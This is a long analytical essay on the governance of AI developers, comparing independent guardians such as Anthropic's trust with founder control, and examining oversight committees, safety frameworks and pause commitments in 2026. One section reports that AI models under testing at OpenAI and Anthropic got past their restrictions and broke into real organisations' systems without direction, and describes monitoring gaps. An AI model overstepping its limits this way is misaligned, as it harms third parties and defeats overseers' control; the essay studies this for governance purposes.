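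The founders' share protects them from investors, and it protects the trust too as long as the founders support it. Their 50.1% does not let them abolish the trust alone, because Delaware law requires the board to approve a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it, and the trust elects most of the board. The founders would need the trust's directors to cooperate or would have to use whatever override the agreements give them and the employees. The main danger to the trustees has shifted from a revolt by investors to a dispute in which employees side with the founders.

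If the founders' share ends and an 85% rule still exists, investors would in theory regain the power to remove the trust, but at a listed company they would find it very hard to use. Many small shareholders never vote, and if the threshold counts all voting shares, a motion would fail if holders of more than 15% of them didn't vote. The rule would protect good trustees from impatient investors, but it would also make bad trustees almost impossible to remove.

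## Independent guardians and controlling founders compared

Some scholars predict that guardians such as Anthropic's trustees will do too little, because the people their company depends on will wear them down. Others predict that they will do too much and defeat their own mission. A founder who holds most of the votes is the main alternative protection against investors, and has different weaknesses.

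### Why guardians might do too little

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the idea of "amoral drift" in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) to explain why a listed company might abandon its social aims even if most of its shareholders shared them.

Suppose a shareholder owns $1,000 of stock in a clean company and would give up $300 to stop it from polluting. A bidder who plans to pollute offers $1,100 for the shares. If the decision were this shareholder's alone, they would refuse. But with thousands of shareholders, one refusal might have a one in 1,000 chance of stopping the takeover, so refusing is worth 30 cents to the shareholder and could cost them $100, and nearly everyone sells. Managers who expect such a bid may start polluting first, to raise the share price and keep their jobs.

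Hart and Zingales suggested protecting a company's aims through its charter, unequal voting rights or a self-perpetuating board like a charity's. Roberto Tallarita warned in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that AI developers with such protections could drift anyway. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), the *Harvard Law Review* note on "superstakeholders", argues that OpenAI and Anthropic had guarded against the wrong group. As private companies, they had no dispersed shareholders who might give up the company's aims for profit. The note says the pressure came from staff and suppliers who owned equity and could severely damage the company by leaving.

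A sale of employees' shares in early 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year before, so staff had a lot to lose if the board slowed the company down. Altman also told an interviewer in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

The argument has three premises: the company depends on people it cannot replace, those people choose profit when it conflicts with the mission, and the guardian has nothing comparable to withhold from them. The second premise is the least certain, since many staff joined for the mission, and the note concedes that it can only speculate about what happened at OpenAI in 2023. But a company can drift from its mission even if its staff support it, because an engineer who would vote for caution may still see no point in being the only one to resign.

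Research on foundation-owned companies, which are common in Denmark, suggests what might slow the drift. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, 2021), which the note draws on, found that these companies do better when there is some distance between the foundation's directors and the company's managers, and when the directors think of themselves as "virtual owners". A good guardian therefore has to be both independent and closely engaged, which is difficult. OpenAI's overlapping boards provide engagement but little distance. Anthropic's trustees have the distance, but they serve one-year terms and, according to the note, are unlikely to come to feel like owners.

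*Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), the announcement of the report on Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, makes the most sweeping version of this prediction. It concludes that structures meant to balance profit and public benefit "cannot withstand financial pressure", and that approaching stock market listings increase the pressure. Lévesque's comparison is useful because Google has no guardian. If OpenAI and Anthropic make the same choices as Google, their guardians have probably made little difference.

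However, all three compete for the same customers, researchers and chips, which could make them behave alike even if each guardian had some effect. Anthropic's trustees also did not fill a majority of board seats until April 2026, so most of the company's record dates from before they could have changed much.

### Why guardians might do too much

Fried and Reiter start by agreeing with drift theorists that nobody can measure how much a company has benefited humanity, so nobody can reward a guardian for doing it well. If investors also cannot dismiss the guardian, the guardian can spend other people's money without gaining from success or losing from failure. Such a guardian might give in to pressure, but might also follow a personal conviction in ways that badly harm the company and the mission. Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's.

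Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control through two classes of shares after it listed in 1984. By 1999 its stock had fallen almost 50% from its peak, and potential buyers were interested. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed in the deal to an 11-member board whose nine independent directors would choose their own colleagues and successors.

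The board could protect the social mission and the brand by stopping the chief executive from licensing the brand in ways the board reasonably considered harmful. But Unilever appointed the chief executive and so controlled daily operations.

For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disputes private. When the chief executive proposed closing a Vermont factory in 2008, the board objected and, by the board's account, Unilever backed down. The directors sometimes considered suing. The arrangement probably worked best in this period, when the guardians had some influence and the owner tolerated it.

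In July 2020 the Ben & Jerry's board decided to end sales in Israeli settlements in the territories Israel captured in 1967. The Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, kept selling there because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live. In July 2021 the company announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a statement that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board publicly disowned that statement.

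More than 30 American states had laws against dealing with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the territories under the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. This let the sales continue despite the directors' attempt to stop them.

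The board sued Unilever the next month. A settlement in December 2022 included two payments of $2.5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups and a promise to buy Palestinian almonds, but the board sued again in 2024 over how Unilever was carrying out the settlement. In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that made chair Anuradha Mittal and two other directors ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned instead of signing Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two company appointees on the board. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes.

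### Who lost at Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter report that Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in value around the time of the announcement. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever also published disappointing results that July, so neither figure isolates the cost of the dispute. Fried is also not a wholly detached observer, having disclosed work as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

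The damage to the directors' mission is clearer, since they sued to stop the transfer to Zinger. But Zinger did not receive the English-language trademarks, and the directors extracted money for causes they supported.

Van den Hoek (2025) argues instead, in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, that the independent directors' formal control of the board proved "surprisingly resilient" and protected the social mission far better than Unilever's other contractual promises did. Magnum has since forced the directors out, which weakens this conclusion. But the arrangement lasted about 25 years, much longer than any guardian at an AI developer has served.

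The directors could forbid a licence but could not run the business, so Unilever sold it. At OpenAI in 2023, the directors had formal control of everything, but the staff could leave. In both cases the mission suffered because the guardians lost. If they had won, investors might still have lost a lot of money, but the guardians would not have brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Drift theorists can therefore cite both cases as evidence that guardians have too little power. Either way, guardians need to know before they act whether they can enforce a decision.

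Even if guardians win, that might not be enough. Fried and Reiter point out that if only one or two developers have guardians, rivals can take up the profitable projects those guardians reject.

### Missions that need profits

Some companies have lived with guardians for decades, but their missions seldom conflict with profit.

| Company | Guardian | Outside investors | Conflict between mission and profit |
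|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | Self-perpetuating directors | Yes, through its parent | Can be severe |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Yes | Can be severe |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes | Can be severe |
| Hershey | A trust that supports a school | Yes | Usually minor |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation that funds research and other causes | Yes | Usually minor |
| Patagonia | A purpose trust | None | No investors to object |

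The trust that controls Hershey, the chocolate maker, has about 80% of the votes and uses its income to support a school for children from poor families. Its trustees serve the school by helping Hershey make money, which is usually what other shareholders want too. Fried and Reiter conclude that Hershey's success under the trust should not reassure OpenAI's investors.

Even Hershey's trustees have clashed with investors. In 2002 they put the company up for sale to diversify the trust's assets, then abandoned the sale after local protests and a lawsuit by Pennsylvania's attorney general. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008) that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion.

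The foundation that controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, must provide a stable basis for the company's business and fund research. In October 2025 the company's chair and six other independent directors announced they would leave after a disagreement with the foundation, which thought the board had reacted too slowly to changes in the market for weight-loss drugs. The foundation's chair, a former chief executive of the company, took over as the company's chair.

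This is strong evidence that a guardian can replace much of a board and keep control. But the foundation wanted the company to compete harder, which probably made the change easier for staff and investors to accept. A guardian who replaced directors to slow a company down would meet more resistance.

### How much three companies can show

Fried and Reiter count only three companies in which guardians can override investors for the sake of a sharply conflicting mission. Two of the three have had a public breakdown, but that fraction doesn't account for how long each arrangement lasted. If one counts Ben & Jerry's until 2021, OpenAI since 2019 and Anthropic since 2023, the three arrangements total about 32 years, with two breakdowns, or about 6% a year. At that rate, the chance of a breakdown is 17% over three years and 58% over 14. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be below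 1% or above 20% a year.

The count also over-represents guardians who do too much, because their failures end up in court and in the newspapers. A guardian who should have stopped a release and did not may leave no trace. Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians always fail, and they doubt that OpenAI's present directors will repeat the events of 2023 in the short run. They worry more about unknown successors in a changed world.

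Gioino reports that neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati adopted a guardian at the companies they started after leaving OpenAI. Fried told Gioino that someone might copy Anthropic's structure if it works for 10 or 15 years. Copying it then would be too late to help if the shorter forecasts of transformative AI are right.

### The guardian DeepMind never got

DeepMind's founders tried to secure a guardian when they sold the company to Google in 2014. According to Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), the two companies signed an agreement that would put an ethics board in control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created. Google never publicly named the board's members.

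The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. Parmy Olson reported in *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) that they had considered a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review its work. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

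DeepMind had most of its bargaining power before its sale to Google, when it could still refuse the deal. By 2019, when it lost £477 million and its parent wrote off a £1.1 billion debt, it could not credibly threaten to leave. Ben & Jerry's did better because it got detailed powers into the contract before its own sale closed and had a separate board that could sue.

The failure also shows that a controlling founder differs from an independent guardian. Alphabet could not plausibly blame its investors for the refusal, because Larry Page and Sergey Brin controlled a majority of its votes. They could have given DeepMind its independence even if every other shareholder had objected.

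### The case for a founder in control

Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani make the best-known argument for founder control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). A founder may have a plan that would earn unusually high returns but that outsiders cannot evaluate, because they lack the founder's information or disagree with the founder's judgment. Investors who could dismiss the founder might do so before the plan had time to work. A founder with control can see the plan through, and all shareholders benefit in proportion to their holdings.

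This defence covers only business plans that eventually make money. A founder can use the same votes to protect a mission that costs money, but investors then have no promise of a later reward. If a safety delay costs a company $10 billion, a founder who owns 30% loses $3 billion, while one who owns 2% loses only $200 million. A founder with a small stake therefore loses less by being careful, but also by wasting the company's money on a pet project.

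In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel accept that founder control may be worth having at first, but argue that it should not last forever. A founder who suits a young company may no longer suit it 20 years later, when the market has changed or the founder has aged. Their examples include Sumner Redstone, who controlled the media company Viacom into his nineties while others fought in court over his mental capacity.

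Bebchuk and Kastiel also explain why founders do not give up control when it stops being useful. Suppose ending founder control would raise a company's value by $20 billion, and the founder values being in charge at $2 billion. A founder with a 30% stake would gain $6 billion and should agree, but one with a 5% stake would gain only $1 billion and should refuse. Founders who sell or give away shares therefore become less willing to give up control as their financial stake shrinks. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that unequal voting rights expire after a set period, such as 10 or 15 years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them.

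### What happens as these companies age

Studies of share prices broadly support Bebchuk and Kastiel. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared American companies whose shares carried unequal votes with similar companies whose shares did not. Investors valued the companies with unequal votes more highly when they listed, but the premium shrank and on average became a discount about six to nine years later.

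Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported a related result in *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2018). He compared 157 companies that had listed with unequal voting rights. Seven or more years after listing, those that planned to keep the unequal rights permanently traded at a significant discount to those whose unequal rights would expire. The expiry date may not explain the difference, because companies that choose one may be better run.

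| Company | Year of listing | When the premium would usually have gone |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (as Google) | 2004 | 2010–2013 |
| Meta (as Facebook) | 2012 | 2018–2021 |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | 2026 | 2032–2035 |

If the decisive period for AI comes within two or three years, SpaceX and Anthropic will still be at the age when founder control tends to help. An expiry date in 2033 would make little difference during that period. If full automation arrives in 2040, which is Erdil's median forecast, both companies would be well past the age when founder control usually becomes a burden.

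These findings should not give much comfort. The studies measure share value, and a founder who is good for the share price may still be careless about the public. Years since listing may also be a poor measure of a company's age. If founder control loses its value because the business outgrows the founder's knowledge, and AI compresses ten years of change into two, the decline could begin almost at once.

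Permanent control could also matter more after the decisive period than during it. A founder who keeps control of an ordinary company for too long mainly hurts its shareholders, but one who permanently controls the most capable AI in the world could affect everyone, and no later vote could correct the mistake. An expiry date on the founder's control might therefore be valuable for deciding who directs transformative AI after it is built, even if the date makes no difference to how that AI is built.

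### Meta and SpaceX

Meta shows that voting control can protect a founder's job without freeing him from investor pressure. Its virtual reality division, Reality Labs, lost more than $60 billion from 2020 to 2024. Few ordinary chief executives would have survived such losses, but Zuckerberg had enough votes to stop investors from removing him. When Meta's shares fell by about 64% in 2022, however, he announced some 21,000 job cuts within a few months. The fall had reduced the value of the shares Meta uses to pay its staff.

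Zuckerberg has also changed course on AI. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), he argued for letting anyone download and modify Meta's models, but in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. The second position may well be wiser, since nobody can recall a published model. But shareholders who disagreed with either had no practical way to overrule him.

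At xAI, the founder's control outlasted the company's formal mission. Musk set up the company as a public benefit corporation in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024. In August 2024 Musk sued OpenAI for allegedly betraying its mission, and, as Gioino notes, a jury decided against him in May 2026. No independent body at xAI had the power to object to the company's change of status, and few outsiders knew about it for more than a year.

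### What each form of control leaves open

| Danger | Guardian with no financial stake | Founder with most of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Investors elect directors who put profit first | Prevents it, if the guardian chooses most of the board | Prevents it |
| A hostile bidder wants the company | Can usually prevent it | Can prevent it |
| Suppliers or new investors withhold support | Little protection | Little protection |
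| Staff threaten to leave | Little protection | Some, if staff are loyal to the founder |
| The founder's aims change | Can act, if it can replace the chief executive | No protection |
| The founder dies or becomes incapable | Can choose new leaders | Depends on who gets the votes |
| The guardian misjudges or goes astray | No protection | The founder may be able to resist |

A founder who runs the company has practical control that guardians usually lack. The founder knows what staff are working on, can delay a project without calling a vote, and probably hired many of the people who would have to carry out the delay. Guardians are more independent, but they rely on the managers they oversee for information and cooperation.

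Founder control is only as reliable as the founder's intentions. Those intentions can change for ordinary reasons, such as age, new friends, political ambition or rivalry with another company, and success may change them too. A founder who sincerely promised in 2023 to share control of a powerful AI had little to share at the time, and the promise becomes much harder to keep once the AI exists.

Dividing control among several founders reduces this risk. If each founder has a 10% chance of abandoning the mission, a company controlled by one founder faces a 10% risk. If seven founders share control, decisions take four votes, and the founders change their minds independently, the risk falls to about 0.3%. But founders who are friends, work together, read the same news and own the same stock will not decide independently, so the real figure is probably much closer to 10%.

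A guardian is most valuable when a founder's aims have changed, but it may also be weakest then, because longtime employees may side with the founder. Anthropic's trustees face this danger too, since the founders and employees can together overrule them.

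## Oversight and safety commitments under fast capability growth

A guardian can stop a dangerous project only if it learns of the project in time, and fast progress makes that less likely. Developers have also been rewriting their safety frameworks, the published policies on which safeguards or pauses apply once a model reaches a given capability. Either trend can weaken a guardian without changing its legal powers.

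### Five things a committee needs

Suppose a company is about to train, use or release a dangerous model. A board or committee needs five things to stop it:

1. Notice: someone tells the members that a decision is coming or that something has gone wrong.
2. Understanding: the members can judge how serious the danger is, with expert help if necessary.
3. Time: they can meet and decide before the step becomes irreversible.
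4. Authority: managers have to obey the decision.
5. Willingness: enough members will vote for it despite the cost.

If any one of these five needs is unmet, the committee cannot stop a dangerous decision. If each has a 90% chance of being met, and the chances are independent, all five are met only 59% of the time. Improving a need that is already mostly met achieves little. A committee that hears of 30% of dangerous decisions, and has a 90% chance of meeting each of the other four needs, can stop about 20% of all dangerous decisions. Perfect legal authority would raise that to 22%, but hearing of twice as many decisions would raise it to 39%.

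Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, define control similarly and add that someone must answer for failing to use it. They propose that developers publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it.

Fast progress mainly makes it harder for an oversight body to learn about decisions, understand new models and act in time. Staff make more decisions between meetings, so managers report a smaller share of them. Each new model can do things the body's members have not seen before, and they have less time before the next launch. They also become less willing to delay a launch, because a month's delay puts the developer further behind when rivals improve every month.

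An oversight committee can keep its authority but have it apply to the wrong event. Developers use new models internally, for example to write code and do research, before customers get them. A committee that can only block a release has no direct say during that period, even though a model could already damage the company's own systems or someone else's. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor.

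### Delays at OpenAI and advice at Anthropic

Zico Kolter's testimony of May 2026 is the best public evidence that an oversight body at an AI developer has delayed a model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally requested two delays. Kolter said that it had also often asked for more information or data before its final review, and that these requests delayed models too. Not For Private Gain calls this encouraging but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee used its powers.

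The informal delays may be the better sign of control. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the number of decisions changed after a challenge is a better measure of control than the number of stops. By that measure, the committee knew in advance about at least some releases and had enough authority to make managers wait. But the lack of resistance suggests that managers gave up fairly little by waiting, so they might be less cooperative if a delay required a larger sacrifice.

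Anthropic's trustees reportedly advised the company on the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. If the report is right, the trustees knew about an important decision and someone wanted their opinion. This is weak evidence about their authority, because they could not have ordered managers to follow the advice, and managers may have favoured a limited release anyway.

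### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had got past their restrictions and broken into computer systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face without any person directing them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Not For Private Gain's report together show what staff knew and decided.

| Date | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
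| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed models breaking their restrictions |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to a security evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 5 July | Staff opened a security incident after an internal service failed |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the evaluations after repairs |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems |
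| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its models to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role |

About six weeks passed between the first signs and the break-in at Hugging Face, long enough for even a slow committee to meet, so lack of time was not the main problem. The first failure was that the leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant the team's observations in May had been. In addition, the responders in June saw a connection but misjudged it. Some staff may have come to see such behaviour as normal, since one employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

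OpenAI already used automated monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The committee's role in these events is mostly unknown. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures. If it had, its members either misjudged the danger or were unwilling to act.

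The committee's power to halt releases would not have helped, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The committee could still have asked for reports on security tests, but its part-time members have no known staff.

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It also extended its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Fortune (2026) reported experts' estimates that investigating the incident had taken another $4 million to $15 million of computing. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to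 the incident, though the incident had made them more urgent.

For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. No committee can meet that fast, but it can approve the rule in advance and check that staff follow it, much as stock exchanges set beforehand how far prices may fall before trading stops.

Restarting a run, unlike stopping one, is rarely urgent, so a company could let any responder stop a run but require the committee's consent to resume it in serious cases. OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can approve a restart but did not mention the committee. Under a consent rule, the committee would have heard about the problem by 7 July, before the break-in at Hugging Face.

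Anthropic, too, discovered incidents in its own tests only after OpenAI's disclosure, when it searched about 141,000 test records. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic also said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. As at OpenAI, the company itself decided to pause, and Nolan mentions no role for the trustees.

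Committees get much of their information from staff, so they depend on staff feeling free to report problems. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the July incident. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the committee and two advisory bodies, that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their side of a dispute, but if they are right about the effect, the committee will learn less from staff.

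Accounts also differ on who does the assessments the committee relies on. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### OpenAI's framework and its narrower companion

By 2025, at least twelve developers had safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most of these frameworks set capability thresholds and name the safeguards a company must have in place before its models cross them.

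The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025 and sets two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open new ones, so it also needs safeguards during development. As The Decoder noted, the internal Safety Advisory Group only advises managers on these safeguards.

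*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase them. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These conditions rule out simply copying a careless rival. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met most of them, while it was losing customers to that rival. If every developer adopted such a clause, one careless release could also loosen safeguards across the industry.

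The framework's larger gap was that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model with Critical capability, as the 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. The company had promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and it planned to update the framework before a model reached that level.

OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version of its safety framework, although it had promised to review the framework at least once a year.

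OpenAI can argue that it kept the substance of its promise. It paused some work on Astra, moved the rest to more secure systems and published the safeguards it was using. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising those safeguards when the framework should already have contained them. The objection seems right, because a company that writes its safety standard after the model is finished will be tempted to choose one the model can meet.

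In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain's comparison shows that it is narrower than the Preparedness Framework, which remains in force.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model reaches Critical capability | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
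| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges thresholds and safeguards | No such role |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered |

Not For Private Gain calls the second document "watered-down" and doubts OpenAI's commitment to whatever that document leaves out. A more innocent explanation is that OpenAI faces legal penalties for breaking the newer framework, and lawyers usually advise a company in that position to promise no more than the law requires. Even so, the commitments that mattered most in the summer of 2026, the promise to halt development and the coverage of internal models, remain voluntary.

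OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company's fullest later statement, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and release. But OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised framework by early December.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a firmer promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its existing safety measures. The promise did not depend on what competitors did, although Anthropic allowed for loosening it substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a catastrophe.

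A 2024 revision widened the exception by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the risk. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

The version of February 2026 dropped the unilateral commitment to pause.

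| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic would stop | Whenever capabilities outgrew its safeguards | If it led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant |
| If rivals continued | It would stop anyway, except in an extreme emergency | It might continue |
| Main duty | Meet set safeguards before going further | Publish regular risk reports and safety plans |

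Anthropic gave several reasons. It said its tests had been less conclusive than it had hoped, so it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. It also said that governments had done little, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against the best-resourced state hackers. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors raced ahead.

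Chris Painter of METR told the magazine he worried that losing clear thresholds could let danger increase gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Critics also argue that the promise was valuable because it applied even when stopping was expensive. Competitors were already racing in 2023, so their racing in 2026 was hardly new. The weakness of the tests was newer, but it could equally have been a reason to pause earlier.

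The current policy does give the trustees a new role in approving some risk reports. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. But if Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report.

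This approval requirement is the closest the trustees come to a veto over a particular model, and it applies to the argument Anthropic is most likely to misuse under pressure. Its value depends on who decides whether a report relies heavily on that argument. If the chief executive decides, a report that puts more weight on Anthropic's own safeguards might never reach the trustees. Sharma asks who makes sure that the company gets the required approvals before it goes ahead.

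### Whether a pause only helps rivals

Both companies' exceptions rest on the same argument, that if a careful developer pauses alone, it only lets less careful developers take the lead. This assumes that the rivals will not slow down, that they are less careful, that the pause is long enough for them to take the lead, and that pausing does not make the careful developer's own models much safer.

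Let *q* be the careful developer's chance of building transformative AI first, *c* the risk of disaster if it does, and *r* the risk if a rival does. The overall risk is *qc* + (1 − *q*)*r*, or *r* − *q*(*r* − *c*). A pause usually lowers both *q* and *c*. It reduces the overall risk if it raises *q*(*r* − *c*), the amount by which the careful developer lowers that risk.

In these invented cases, a rival's lead carries a 10% risk of disaster.

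| Case | Chance of being first | Risk if the careful developer is first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 50% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Short pause with real improvements | 40% | 2% | 6.8% |
| Short pause with no improvements | 40% | 5% | 8.0% |
| Long pause with real improvements | 10% | 2% | 9.2% |

The argument is therefore much stronger against long pauses than short ones. At the recent rate of progress METR has measured, a two-week pause puts a developer about 9% behind in the length of tasks its models can do, while a year's pause puts it behind by a factor of ten. A developer that knows what it needs to fix can justify a short pause even if no other developer pauses.

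The assumption about careless rivals is also easy to abuse, because each developer judges its own carefulness. If two developers each believe they are the safer one, both will race. After the incidents of 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can take for granted that it is safer than the other.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that the developers underinvest in safety so badly that each company would benefit individually from moving more resources into it. If that is right, slowing down somewhat would hurt a developer less than it expects. Customers want reliable models, and a break-in like the one in July is bad for business. But a company can profit from preventing ordinary failures and still spend too little on preventing catastrophes, which would mostly harm other people.

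Anthropic and OpenAI both interrupted training within a few weeks of each other in the summer of 2026, which is weak evidence that rivals sometimes slow down too. Each company had its own incident to deal with, so neither necessarily paused because the other did. Nolan describes them as competing to look attentive to safety while trying not to lose customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

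Boards can also make a pause easier by budgeting for it in advance. Sharma suggests that finance chiefs work out the effect of a 90-day delay before directors approve a launch. Anthropic's commitments due in the year after September 2026 average about $17 billion per 90 days. That is roughly 7% of the cash and short-term investments it had after its listing, so it can afford to wait. A missed revenue target would still hurt the share price and staff pay, which may matter more to the people deciding.

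### Calls to slow down together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. An agreement to slow down then needs penalties. In an assurance game, each side would willingly slow down if it knew the other would, so an agreement only needs a way to check that both are complying. Developers' leaders talk as though they were in an assurance game, but their investors may see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

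On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies within hours. The endorsement required little of them at the time because it supported only an ability to slow down later.

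*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reports that Pachocki believed no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place.

Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its most advanced models more slowly. He promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but said the details needed work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that Altman also called for global standards and said no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable.

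| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Government tools for slowing AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Promised in September; pilot began in November | Promised in September |
| Temporary training pause | Two weeks, with the largest run held for longer | Several weeks |
| Lasting slowdown | Proposes shared limits | Only if the whole industry takes part |

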